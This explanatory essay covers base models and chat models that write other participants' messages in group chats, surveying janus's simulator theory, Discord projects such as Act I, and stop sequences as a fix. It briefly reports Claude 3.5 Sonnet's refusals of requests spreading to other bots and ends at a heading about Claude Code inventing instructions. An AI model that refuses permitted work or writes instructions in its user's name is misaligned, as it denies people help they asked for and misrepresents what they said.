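# Base models that write other participants' messages in group chats

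## Why a base model writes everyone's lines

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers turn it into a chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further to answer as one character, the assistant. Most language models since mid-2023 are chat models, according to Hugging Face's *Chat basics*, the documentation of a widely used software library. Some people still connect base models to group chats as bots, especially on Discord, where many people write in shared channels. Such a bot often writes its own message and then the next few as well, under the names of the people and other bots in the chat.

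In a hypothetical group chat with a bot, Alice writes that her sourdough has come out flat again, and Bob asks how old her starter is. The bot's software copies both messages into plain text, each on its own line after the writer's name and a colon. It adds a last line that reads "Bot:" and sends the text to the model. The model writes a sensible reply, saying that the starter's age matters less than the temperature and asking how warm Alice's kitchen is. Then it starts a new line with Alice's name and writes that the kitchen is about sixteen degrees. On the next line, it writes a message from Bob recommending the top of the fridge. The real Alice and Bob have typed nothing since the bot's turn began. The lines the model wrote for them are invented messages, meaning messages it writes under the name of someone other than Bot.

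### How the extra messages come about

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model down as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. For every token it knows, the model gives the probability that it comes next, assuming the text comes from the same sort of source as the training data. To produce a whole message, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the end of the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats these steps.

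Nothing in that loop corresponds to a message or a turn. After "Bot:", the likely tokens are ones that begin a reply about bread. After a sentence or two, the most likely token is a line break, because chat messages are short. The program adds the line break to the text and runs the model again, and what follows a line break in a chat log is nearly always somebody's name. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the model gives Alice 45%, Bob 35%, Bot 15%, and 5% to someone who hasn't spoken yet, and the program draws Alice. The text now ends in "Alice:", and the model continues it just as it continued "Bot:". Random sampling doesn't cause this, since a program that always took the most likely token would also have picked Alice.

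Base models readily write other participants' names because their training sets contain a lot of chat logs. As O'Reilly's *Moving Toward Chat* explains, a base model given the first half of a document will write a plausible second half. A transcript, which is the chat history written out as plain text, is the first half of a chat log. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, included the public logs of the Ubuntu channels on IRC, an older chat system, for their spontaneity. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes all discussions on Ubuntu's IRC since 2004. In the version of these logs that *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes, each document is one channel's chat over a whole day. A model trained on such documents learns from conversations in which people take turns for hours, and seldom from a log that stops after a single reply. The companies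 behind the largest models mostly keep their training data private, but plays, interviews and forum threads also consist of turns between participants, and it's hard to imagine a large scrape of the web without them.

The person who set up the bot knows which name belongs to the model, but the model receives only the characters of the transcript, in which "Bot" is a name like "Alice". *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to working with base models, points out that GPT-style models make no explicit distinction between the original prompt and the text they have added to it. The guide also notes that machine text tends to differ in tone from human text, and that the difference grows as the output gets longer. A good model might therefore detect that one participant writes like a machine. That would help it predict Bot's next line, but it wouldn't make it stop once the line was finished.

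A better introduction to the transcript doesn't solve the problem either. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) describes a trick for getting useful answers out of a base model. The user begins the prompt with a paragraph introducing a conversation between a human, "User", and a very intelligent bot that always answers helpfully, and ends the prompt with "Bot:". A good answer is then the natural continuation, but so is another message from User after it. In the dialogue systems that Shanahan and colleagues describe, an outer program manages the turns by alternating the model's text with the user's, and strips out cues such as "BOT:" before the user sees them. Such a program often relies on a stop sequence, a string of text at which generation ends. Without some such device, the model writes every participant's messages.

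*what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* collects runs in which a base model wrote imaginary conversations between a person and an AI. In one run, the model wrote both the part of a user and the part of a speaker it named GPT-5. GPT-5 works through a puzzle about coloured pennies, the user confirms that the answer is correct and tells GPT-5 to move on, and GPT-5 thanks the user for confirming. The collection includes runs that its author found funny, so we can't use it to estimate how common the behaviour is.

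A rough calculation can at least suggest what to expect. The numbers are again illustrative. Say that each new message after Bot's first reply has a 15% chance of being Bot's. The chance that the next three are all Bot's is then

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.003375,

or about 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of cases at least one of the three carries somebody else's name. And there is usually room for more than three. If the software allows 200 tokens of output and a message takes about 20, ten messages fit: Bot's reply and nine more, of which seven or eight on average would be invented (9 × 0.85 = 7.65).

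This treats the messages as independent, which they aren't. People often send two or three in a row, and a question addressed to Alice makes her more likely to speak next. But the conclusion holds under quite different assumptions. If Bot had a 50% chance of writing each message, it would still write three in a row only one time in eight. For even odds of writing all nine further messages, Bot would need about a 93% chance of writing each one, a far larger share than one participant would normally have in a group chat.

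### janus's "Simulators"

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous researcher janus published "Simulators", an essay on the forum LessWrong about what kind of AI a base model is. It grew out of many hours with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before there were capable language models, people who wrote about AI safety divided AI into a few kinds. Scott Alexander, who discussed the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, lists them as agents, which pursue their own goals; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which answer questions. janus argues that GPT is none of these. It can produce text in which somebody pursues a goal or answers a question, but only when the text would continue that way.

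Janus proposes calling the model itself a "simulator", a fixed rule that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. "Simulacra" are the things that appear in the text when someone runs the rule repeatedly. Most of the interesting ones are characters, though they needn't be.

janus explains the distinction by way of physics. The laws of physics move every object there is, including students in exam halls, yet when a student gets an answer wrong nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. The failure belongs to the student. In the same way, janus holds, knowledge and aims belong to the characters in the text, and the model is the law under which all of them move. Astral Codex Ten adds a second image, that of masks. Ask the model to be Darth Vader and it will threaten you; in another conversation it will write that it likes you. Alexander treats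 the two replies as two masks on one model, and neither as the model's own opinion.

On this view, the sourdough channel contains three simulacra, Alice, Bob and Bot, and the model is none of them. The software requests a continuation after "Bot:", but that doesn't tie the model to Bot. When Bot's line ends, the model generates the next line by the same rule, whoever the speaker is. janus also writes that characters of this kind can exist side by side in one scene and can disappear when the scene changes. In a group chat, this means Bot can disappear from the text generated after its own name. Alice and Bob might discuss ovens for eight messages without Bot, and the model would be working normally.

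The essay doesn't discuss group chats, though. It mentions Discord only once, in a footnote giving the source of a remark. The closest passages are about stories with several characters and about a single model that predicts several interacting agents. janus also mentions that GPT-3 kept answering its own questions with more questions, which is at least related to the behaviour here. Fiora applies the theory to chatrooms in a preface to a hand-bound collection of janus's essays, described in *I handbound a book of Janus's essays for my girlfriend*. Fiora says that a base model can simulate one person trying to make friends in a chatroom and can simulate the whole room equally well. This is a fair application of janus's theory and a short step from it, but janus wasn't writing about bots like those in Act I, a later Discord project in which people and several models talk together.

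### What the theory adds to plain prediction

Next-token prediction and the format of chat logs explain the extra lines in the sourdough conversation, the choice of names and the failure to stop, without the word "simulator". The model wrote "Alice:" because chat logs have a name after a line break and Bot had just asked Alice a question. Saying "because it was simulating Alice" is a poor explanation by comparison.

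Some critics think this is true in general. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* credits the essay with breaking old assumptions about language models, but agrees with an earlier critic, Beth Barnes, that it misleads people who take it literally. The post gives the example of a model writing reviews of nonexistent films under the names of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of a truthful person ought to admit to never having heard of the film. Plain prediction explains these reviews better, because a text that starts as a film review usually continues as one. An invented Alice would presumably have the same weakness, and might express firm views on a film that doesn't exist.

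The theory does help prevent one mistake. Someone who thinks of Bot as the model will see the invented messages as a malfunction, or as the model impersonating Alice for some purpose of its own. janus's terms distinguish the model from the characters it writes. Bot and Alice may both have purposes in the text, but the rule that produces them doesn't serve either one's purposes. A careful person could work this out from next-token prediction alone, but many people don't, and naming the distinction makes it easier to see. One commenter on the essay suggested working out which real process most likely produced the text so far, then predicting what that process would write next. The process behind the sourdough transcript is a channel with three participants, so the predicted text includes messages from all of them.

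*The Compleat Cybornaut* defends "simulator" on these modest grounds, as a picture that helps some people make good predictions, not as a rival claim about the facts. janus later described the simulator essay as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, but its vocabulary has lasted. Shanahan and colleagues adopted it, and Anthropic lists the essay among the forerunners of its persona selection model, which describes the assistant in chat models as a character. Alexander has since gone further, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that too much stress on next-token prediction confuses levels of description, since at the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human predicts sense data. That seems right as a warning against saying that a model "just" predicts tokens. But token prediction is the right level for the narrow question of why Alice's name appears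 in Bot's output.

The word "simulation" can also suggest too much about what an invented message is. In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that a model's output doesn't correspond to one simulated reality but reflects all the hidden circumstances that could have led to the text so far, each with some probability. The transcript doesn't reveal whether Alice's kitchen is cold, so the model's probabilities cover both cold and warm kitchens, and sixteen degrees was one random draw from them. Shanahan and colleagues, who like the simulator vocabulary, make a similar point with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays the game, and then has it generate its final answer again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well, because it never settled on one. Similarly, in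 a second run of the sourdough transcript, Alice's kitchen may be twenty-four degrees, or Bob may speak first, and neither version is evidence about the real Alice's kitchen.

Some people dispute even the modest version of the theory. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that nobody seemed to disagree with janus's essay, and the commenter violet hour replied with a list of people who did. The main objection on the list comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and reviewed the essay there in the replies. Habryka takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by stepping it forward through time, and he thinks GPT probably doesn't work that way inside. For example, a web page might give a hash (a scrambled code computed from some text) and then the text itself. The person who made the page had the text first, computed the hash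 from it, and pasted the two in reverse order. Imitating that person doesn't help a model predict the text from the hash, because the person never had to solve that problem.

Several people answered that Habryka was attacking a claim janus hadn't made. They read the essay as saying that the simulation is the text itself, which grows by one token per time step. By their reading, the essay claims almost nothing about how the model arrives at the probabilities for each token. Habryka then asked what anyone could predict from such a limited claim, since almost any system that runs in steps would count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The best reply was that AlphaZero can't take the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style. AlphaZero is trained to make winning moves regardless of who made the earlier ones, while a base model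 is trained to continue a text with whatever the people in it would plausibly have written next.

That difference matters in a group chat because a base model given a few of Alice's messages can continue in Alice's manner, then in Bob's, and will do so whenever their names come up. Habryka's objection doesn't affect this part of the theory, which concerns only the model's output. The objection does count against inferring from a convincing invented message that the model contains a working copy of Alice, since such a copy isn't needed to explain why her name appeared.

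## Base-model bots on the Discord servers of janus and collaborators

In 2024 a developer known as ampdot started Act I, a project in which people and dozens of bots talked together on Discord. On the charitable fundraising site Manifund, ampdot described it as a community in which human researchers and AI systems are equal members. Any member could start a conversation, choose whom to talk to, or leave halfway through, whereas researchers usually test a language model by submitting questions for an assistant to answer. ampdot expected that many independently run AI systems would one day interact with people and with one another, and thought the usual tests were too contrived to show what those interactions would be like.

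Act I shared its members and channels with Cyborgism, an existing Discord community of people who explore language models by working closely with them. According to ampdot, two moderators had to approve each newcomer. On the Manifund page, ampdot estimated that there were roughly twenty to thirty participants, with three or four active on a typical day, often for hours and in several threads at once. janus was the most active human member. *Janus*, a half-joking profile on the Cyborgism wiki, dates janus's first appearance to 2020, on the Discord server of the research group EleutherAI.

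The bots ran on several chat models and one base model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took part under their own names. So did Hermes 3 and Meta's own Instruct model, two chat models made from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released openly. The other bots were characters, among them Keltham, from the web fiction Project Lawful, and the nineteenth-century French physicist François Arago. The project page lists Keltham with the base-model characters. But when asked which models the bots used, ampdot said that Keltham and a character called January were then running on Claude 3 Opus, and all the other characters on the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. So an anecdote about a bot in Act I is evidence about base models only if we know which model the bot was running on that day.

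Most of the bots used Chapter II, software that grew out of an earlier program from a company ampdot had led. It let members create and alter bots quickly, and ampdot was teaching janus to do so. Several bots could write at the same time, and they did not carry their history between channels. Act I had already reached Discord's limit of 50 bots per server, and ampdot had begun removing inactive ones. Each bot that has spoken recently adds another name that a base model may write next.

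### Characters, drift and invented messages

A bot in such a channel can seem to be somebody else for different reasons. Someone may have set it up as a character, for example by giving a base model a transcript that ends in "Arago:" with a few lines about Arago at the top. It may have drifted and begun to sound like another participant. Or it may have invented a message from someone else, like Alice's line about her kitchen in the sourdough chat. The name in front of the message distinguishes these cases. A person chooses the name of a set character in advance, and a bot that has drifted still writes under its own name. In an invented message, the model itself has written someone else's name.

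In one of ampdot's examples from Act I, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to moderate a debate between Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and a base model's simulation of Claude Opus. The base model was most likely set up to speak as Opus, since taking one side of a debate suggests that it kept up the part for some time. If so, it wasn't inventing another participant's messages, even though the real Claude 3 Opus was also a member. The messages would be invented if, for example, the software had prompted the model for Arago's next line and the model had gone on to write one for Opus, but nothing in ampdot's one-line description suggests that.

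Refusals are the clearest example of drift. ampdot reports on Manifund that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals spread to other bots, including those on base models, which nobody had trained to refuse requests. If Sonnet has declined three times in the last twenty messages, a refusal becomes a more likely continuation after any participant's name, because the transcript now shows participants declining requests. This can happen even if the base model never writes a message for Sonnet. ampdot also saw bots reflect on Sonnet's refusals and become more resistant to them.

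The chat models' behavior also changed over time. Gemini picked up habits from the base models. Several bots running on Claude Opus had different names and prompts, and nobody had told them that they shared a model, but they came to describe themselves as one collective agent, while each still wrote only its own messages.

The same dependence on the transcript makes base models hard to steer. janus calls this "the problem of the necessity of diegetic interfaces" in a comment assembled mostly from Discord messages (*All of janus's Comments + Replies*). Something is diegetic if it happens inside a story, where the characters can hear it. To change what a base model writes next, janus has to change something in the text the model is continuing. A member of Act I with no access to a bot's settings has to do this by posting another message, and a message from Sonnet will influence the bot in the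 same way.

Another of ampdot's examples is indirect evidence about invented messages. Arago called on Opus to make Llama 3.1 405B Instruct coherent again. If ampdot's list of models applies to that day, Arago was running on base Llama. A message from Opus is about the most likely text to follow a call for Opus, so the model would probably have written Opus's reply too if nothing had prevented it. But ampdot presents the episode as cooperation between different agents, which requires that the reply came from the real Opus. Chapter II presumably stopped Arago's text before the reply or discarded whatever came after the call.

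There is little evidence beyond inferences like this. No known first-hand account by janus, ampdot or another member describes a base-model bot on these servers writing messages for the people or bots around it. It is unclear whether Chapter II deleted such messages, posted them under the bot's own name, or kept them on purpose. If the software deleted them in the sourdough channel, Alice would see a normal reply about temperature. If it posted everything, she would see one long message from Bot, including lines written in her name about how cold her kitchen is, and that message would become part of the transcript for the next bot.

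The easily found evidence about Act I is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have published a rate for invented messages. Other accounts may well exist but be hard to find, since the channels are invitation-only and members share much of what they see in Twitter posts. The data needed to calculate a rate may have existed, since ampdot expected Act I to produce 15 to 45 gigabytes of logs a day and wanted to keep the prompts and outputs for later analysis.

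### ChapterX and prefill mode

Antra Tessera asked in a comment on Act I's fundraising page for a chance to take part. In 2025 Tessera and janus founded Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco. It studies language models partly by watching them in live group settings, because it holds that isolated tests miss most of what is interesting about them.

Anima Labs' program for Discord bots is ChapterX. When a bot is due to speak, ChapterX fetches the channel's recent messages from Discord, and a software library called Membrane converts them into a request in the format the model's provider accepts. ChapterX logs both the request and the response. Anima Labs' *ChapterX* calls the program a research instrument because researchers can look up exactly what the model received.

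For chat models, that format usually has two labels, "user" and "assistant", which suit a conversation between one person and one chatbot. In the sourdough channel, Alice and Bob would both be labeled "user", as would any other bot, and only Bot would be "assistant". Anima Labs' *Connectome Ecosystem*, an overview of the institute's software, calls these categories artificial. Membrane instead stores each message with its author's name.

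ChapterX can still use the two labels, in its chat mode. In prefill mode, it writes the channel out as a transcript, as the sourdough bot's software did. A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's output, which the model then continues. In Anima Labs' example, Alice asks Claude what it thinks about meta-cognition, and Bob says he is curious too. The last line contains only Claude's name, and the model continues from there.

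Anima Labs describes this as the honest way to represent a group conversation, and the argument has some force. If Alice asks Bob how old his starter is, she isn't a user making a request of an assistant, and labeling her question that way misrepresents the situation to the model. A program in chat mode could put names inside the user's messages to show who said what, but it would still present every remark as if it were addressed to the assistant. Prefill mode also distorts the situation, because it puts Alice's and Bob's words at the start of the chat model's output, where the model's own words normally go.

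This is also why the format can lead a chat model to continue as the next speaker. Chat models learn to produce a special end-of-turn token when their answer is finished. After writing Claude's message, the model can produce that token, or it can write a line break and "Alice:". Its training makes it more likely to end the turn, while the pattern of the transcript makes it more likely to continue. A sample configuration for ChapterX includes the last 400 messages. In a busy channel, the transcript would then contain nearly four hundred messages followed directly by another message, all inside what looks like the model's own turn, and none followed by the end of a turn. Which influence is stronger will depend on the model, and Anima Labs doesn't seem to have published figures.

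Another sample setting allows the model 2,000 tokens, enough for a hundred extra messages of 20 tokens each. Anima Labs' introductions to ChapterX and Membrane don't explain what the software does with messages that a model writes for other participants.

Prefill mode no longer works with every chat model. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, says in its release notes *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefills. Requests ending with assistant text had been failing, sometimes silently, so Agno's software now adds a user message at the end. Someone who wants a recent Claude in a Discord channel therefore has to use chat mode or put the transcript elsewhere, such as in a user message. ChapterX's sample settings name two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

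### Research material or fault

According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, many people in the cyborgism community prefer base models to chat models for their breadth, creativity and flexibility, even though base models are harder to control. That flexibility includes writing the next person's message. Anima Labs values channels with several models because contact with other models changes how each one's character develops. ampdot told a prospective member that Act I's priority was to discover unplanned behaviour through "high levels of antifragile chaos". People with these aims have little reason to suppress strange output before looking at it. However, their remarks are about base models and mixed channels in general, and none of them specifically praises invented messages.

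An invented message can at least show what a model has inferred about a participant. janus tested the GPT-4 base model in the opposite direction, by giving it comments from LessWrong and having it predict who wrote them. It gave a 92% probability to the right name for a comment by Gwern and 6% for one by Beth Barnes. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, pointed out that Gwern is a particularly easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. A model that recognises a writer's style can probably also imitate it when given the writer's name. Its invented messages might then be quite convincing for a well-known member, and much less so for a participant who has written only a few lines.

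Better imitations can cause more trouble if the software posts them. Someone reading the channel may believe that Alice really described her kitchen. Invented messages can also corrupt researchers' evidence. Suppose a base-model bot writes a refusal under Sonnet's name and the software posts it. Other bots read it and refuse too, and an observer concludes that Sonnet's refusals are spreading, even though Sonnet didn't write the first one. In an ordinary assistant, the extra messages are unwelcome because a user who asks one question wants one answer. The extra text also costs money, even if the software deletes it, and ampdot was already budgeting $1,500 a month for tokens.

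Outsiders also criticise the way this community gathers its evidence. Cube Flipper's *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), a sympathetic account written with three of the institute's members, acknowledges that their relaxed standards have brought accusations of confirmation bias. Cube Flipper replies that without such work nobody would have noticed how unusual Claude 3 Opus's personality was. That may be so, and people often first notice a behaviour through informal observation, but they can't use it to measure how frequent the behaviour is. Counting invented messages wouldn't be hard. ChapterX already logs each response, and Arc, a web chat program that Anima Labs also makes, can draw many continuations from the same point in a conversation. A researcher could draw a hundred continuations of one transcript, without cutting them short, and count how many go on to write under another participant's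 name.

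## Cutting off the extra messages

Chat software usually keeps out invented messages by ending the model's text just before the first one. Before each of Bot's turns in the sourdough chat, the software collects the names of everyone who has written in the channel. It turns each name into a stop sequence by adding a line break before it and a colon after it. It then sends the transcript, ending in "Bot:", and the stop sequences to the server that runs the model.

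As the model writes, the server compares the new text with every string on the list. Bot's reply about the temperature doesn't match any of them, but the line break, "Alice" and colon that the model writes next do. The server then stops generation, removes the matched characters and returns the text before them. The channel receives a normal reply, and the model stops before writing the part about sixteen degrees.

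The stop sequence needs the line break before the name because, if it were just "Alice", a reply beginning "Alice, how warm is your kitchen?" would come back empty. The list should also include Bot's own name, or a second message from Bot would be returned as part of the first, along with its label.

The software can also let the model write until it reaches its token limit, then search the text and delete everything from the first match onward. A reply in *Limit chatbot response to one line*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that the result is the same. This method costs more, though. If the reply takes up 20 of 200 tokens, the bot's owner also pays for the 180 that are discarded.

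BigCode, an open collaboration that builds language models for programming, added stop sequences to the chat mode of its public demo in April 2023. Project member loubnabnl (2023) proposed the six lines of code in *Stop generation at \nHuman and \n---- in Chat mode*, and a colleague merged them the next day. The "\n" stands for a line break. "Human" was evidently the user's label, and the dashes presumably separated one sample conversation from the next, so a model that didn't stop at them could have begun a new conversation.

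SillyTavern, a program for role-playing with language models, has a setting that adds the names of the user and the character to the stop strings. SillyTavern's *Context Template* recommends leaving it on "to prevent model impersonation". Another setting stops generation at the separators between example dialogues, for models that tend to write whole blocks of example dialogue.

### Where the matching fails

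A list of names can't include someone the model has made up. In the invented figures for the sourdough chat, one new message in twenty came from a person who hadn't spoken yet. If the model names this person Priya, no stop sequence matches "Priya:", so her message is posted as part of Bot's, and generation continues until the model writes a listed name. At that rate, a bot that replies a hundred times a day would post about five messages containing text from a made-up person. The software could instead cut at any line that starts with a word and a colon, but that would also cut off a bread recipe just before "Ingredients:".

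The list can also miss real participants. If Alice changes her nickname to AliceBakes, the software may list only the new name while the older part of the transcript still has "Alice:", which the model can easily copy. Matches must also be exact. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that stop strings are case-sensitive, so "ALICE:" would get through. A change of format would too. Many IRC logs put names in angle brackets, and a base model trained on plenty of them might switch to that style. Giving each account one fixed label in the transcript, whatever its current nickname, solves the nickname problem but not the problems with case and format.

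Sometimes the software cuts off a reply that it should have let through. Suppose Bob asks Bot to sum up the discussion, and Bot writes an opening sentence followed by a line for each person, the first starting with "Alice:". The server treats that line as Alice's next message, so the channel gets only the opening sentence. BigCode's stop sequence was riskier because it had no colon after "Human". A line starting with "Human error" would have triggered it, and so would one starting with "HumanEval", a well-known programming test that people might well ask a coding assistant about.

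Stopping at every line break works whatever name the model writes next, including Priya, AliceBakes and "ALICE:", and it suits a bot that only makes short remarks. But it also cuts off a recipe, a list or a piece of code after the first line, and if the model starts its reply on a new line, the reply is empty. SillyTavern's *Advanced Formatting* gives a sample list with three entries: a line break, a line break followed by "User:", and a line break followed by "Char:". In practice, the second and third are redundant because the first would always match before them.

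A busy channel can also have more participants than the number of stop sequences the interface accepts. OpenAI's *Create completion* gives a limit of four for the interface that still serves the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenRouter's *Stop* gives the same limit for its service, which passes requests to many companies' models. A developer who tried more than four with OpenAI got a "bad request" error, according to the forum thread *LLM Stop Sequences Tokens and Params*.

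Other limits vary widely. Google documented a maximum of five stop sequences for its Gemini interface in 2024, though an error message in Drupal's *Gemini API error with empty stopSequences value* gives a range of one to sixteen. For Claude on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS's *Request and Response* puts the maximum at 8,191. Some newer chat models don't accept stop sequences. OpenAI's reference excludes o3 and o4-mini, and a developer in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reports that GPT-5.4 rejects them too.

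On a server with 50 bots, like Act I's, four stop sequences leave most of the names uncovered. The software can choose the names of the four participants most likely to speak next, usually the most recent speakers. If those four account for 70% of the model's probability for the next name, three replies in ten will still run on into somebody else's message. Searching the text after generation works for any number of names, so a program for large channels needs to do this even if it also uses stop sequences.

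### What happens to a message that slips through

An invented message that gets posted to the channel also ends up in the next transcript. Suppose Bot posts its reply with the invented line from Alice about sixteen degrees attached. In the plain-text transcript, that line starts with "Alice:" and looks exactly like one she typed. If Alice asks an hour later how long to let her dough rise, the model will probably answer for a kitchen at sixteen degrees. A made-up participant such as Priya can also keep appearing in the chat because her earlier messages are in the transcript.

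A second effect occurs when the transcript marks the boundaries between messages. The model sees a message from Bot that contains other people's lines, and it may produce more like it. *Statuo's Guide to Getting More Out of Your Bot Chats* describes this, based on Statuo's long experience of role-play, mostly with small models. Bots writing for the user are probably the biggest complaint Statuo hears. In Statuo's view, the worst cause is an opening scene that already does it, for example by having the user accept a game controller and sit down. A bot that has spoken for the user once will tend to keep doing so.

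Statuo's main advice is to edit such lines out before continuing. The habit usually appears in the first few replies, and after some editing, the chat history makes it less likely. Statuo also recommends limiting replies to about 180 to 250 tokens, since a model with tokens left will answer its own question on the user's behalf. In Statuo's experience, telling the model not to speak for the user does little or nothing. These are one person's observations, without counts, but they fit how these models work, because an edited history is better evidence of what comes next than an instruction the history contradicts.

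Editing out an invented line is practical in a private role-play. In a Discord channel, people and other bots may have replied to the line before anyone notices it, and deleting it then leaves their replies without context.

### Letting the model predict the next speaker

A stop sequence discards the name that the model wrote after Bot's reply. That name is the model's prediction of who speaks next, and a program can use it to decide whether Bot should speak at all. Wei, Shuster and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Multi-Party Chat* (2023). They first collected MultiLIGHT, a dataset of 10,917 three-person conversations containing 313,433 messages. Each crowdworker played a character in a fantasy setting, such as a tavern owner or a talking mouse, and could write at any time.

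They compared four designs. In the one closest to a base model in a group chat, the model writes the next speaker's name and then that speaker's message. The software posts the message if the name belongs to a character the model controls, but posts nothing and waits if it belongs to a human. In the sourdough chat, the software would leave "Bot:" off the end of the transcript. Bob has just asked Alice how old her starter is, so the model would most likely write "Alice:", and Bot would stay silent while the real Alice answered.

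Another design had each character decide separately whether to write a message or produce a special token for silence. The remaining two designs used one model to name the next speaker and another to write the message.

Guessing at random among three people gives the right next speaker 33.3% of the time. The design with separate decisions did only slightly better, at about 36%, which Wei and colleagues attribute to errors adding up across the three characters. The model that wrote both name and message reached 49.5%. The smallest model they tested, with 400 million parameters, predicted only the name and did best, at 54.4%.

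These scores are modest, but a free conversation often has no single right answer. Even when the models could read the next message and only had to name its writer, the best model scored 85%.

Wei and colleagues then had crowdworkers chat with two model-controlled characters and rate them. Choosing speakers with the trained model made no clear difference compared with choosing them at random. The researchers suggest that in open-ended role-play it hardly matters who speaks next, as long as the message makes sense. Training on group conversations greatly improved the messages. Raters marked 25.5% of the older model's messages as confusing one character with another, against 2.2% of the new model's, and the average conversation rating rose from 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

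The ratings may understate the value of good timing, because a person who has agreed to play a scene with two bots expects both to talk constantly. Alice and Bob, discussing bread with each other, would probably mind a bot that answered every message.

### How well models judge when to speak

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) tests that second situation, with an AI assistant among people who are mostly talking to one another. Its 216,799 examples come from 16,000 conversations written by GPT-4-turbo, each with two to six human speakers. In each example, a model sees up to eight recent messages and chooses whether to speak. Speaking is right in about 14% of cases, and in most of those nobody has addressed the assistant by name.

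Without special training, most of the chat models spoke far too often. GPT-4o-mini interrupted in 26% of the cases that called for silence, GPT-4.1-mini in 44%, Llama 3.3 70B in 75% and Qwen3-4B in 90%. Qwen3-8B never spoke. Size didn't help much, since Llama 3.3 70B interrupted about as often as Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly a ninth of the parameters.

Training on the examples reversed the problem. The open models larger than 3 billion parameters now interrupted in only 4% to 5% of cases, but they missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. The two smallest models learned to say nothing at all, which is right 86% of the time. Nama and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, and got it to speak up more. Applied to 100 typical turns, their rates for that model come to roughly:

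| Llama 3.1 8B | Interruptions (86 turns call for silence) | Missed chances (14 turns call for speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 63 | 2 |
| Trained on the examples | 4 | 7 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 20 | 3 |

Which of the last two is better depends on the channel. Five times as many interruptions is a serious drawback among friends, but perhaps not in a meeting where the assistant is there to correct mistakes.

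The "right" answers about when an assistant should join in come from GPT-4-turbo, not from people in real group chats. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. But even a base model with a perfect score would still need stop sequences, because the score covers only when Bot starts to speak.

### What the fix leaves unchanged

The forum reply about one-line answers accurately describes stop sequences as "just rules on top of the engine". They don't change the model or its probabilities, so if the owner of the sourdough bot deletes the list of names, the messages from Alice and Bob come back on the next turn.

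OpenAI's interface for base models also offers a stronger tool, which adjusts the probability of chosen tokens before sampling and can effectively ban them. Banning the tokens in Alice's name would prevent "Alice:", but it would also stop Bot from addressing her by name. The model would still compute a high probability for her name, and the software would override it.

Bedrock's response includes the stop sequence that matched, which shows who the model predicted would speak next. A program could log these predictions without generating any invented message in full. OpenAI's response gives only "stop" as the reason, whether the text reached a natural end or a name listed as a stop sequence.

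## Chat models that write the user's turn

Developers train chat models to mark the end of their own turns, so the software running them doesn't need a list of names to stop at. The models rely on a chat template, which is fixed markup that shows where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. If Alice asks a chatbot about her sourdough in a private conversation, the software puts a "user" marker before her question and an end marker after it, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. When it finishes the answer, it produces an end-of-turn token, and the software stops generation and waits for Alice's next message.

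In many chat templates, the turn markers are special tokens that a user can't normally produce by typing, so they have only one meaning, unlike a line that starts with "Alice:".

Models learn the template from example conversations, and developers often score only the assistant's words. The quantity that this training reduces is

L = −Σ mₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token wₜ, and mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turn and 0 for tokens in the user's. Suppose an answer is complete and the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 60%. That token adds about 0.51 to L, and training pushes its probability up. At 99% it would add only 0.01. Alice's question adds nothing, whatever the model would have written in her place.

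This training teaches the model to stop at the end of its turn, but it doesn't erase what the base model learned about how people write. If the software ignored the end-of-turn token and kept sampling, many chat models would probably write the user's next message, since that is what comes next in the conversations they were trained on.

### Gemini's extra prompts

In 2025 a user complained on Google's developer forum that Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental sometimes answered a prompt and then wrote the user's next one (*Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*). The user had asked questions about a document without supplying it. Gemini answered correctly, then wrote a message in which the user promised to provide the text, followed by a text.

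The same user's other examples are less clear. In one, Gemini filled in the verbs in a Spanish exercise, praised the answers, and moved on to the next exercise. The user thought the praise was a user message that Gemini had invented, but Gemini could also have been assessing its own work.

A second user had seen the same behaviour and got some improvement by telling the model not to simulate the user's prompts. The first user guessed that Google had trained the model on too many long conversations about supplied documents. Google didn't explain the behaviour in the thread.

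### Claude Code's invented instructions

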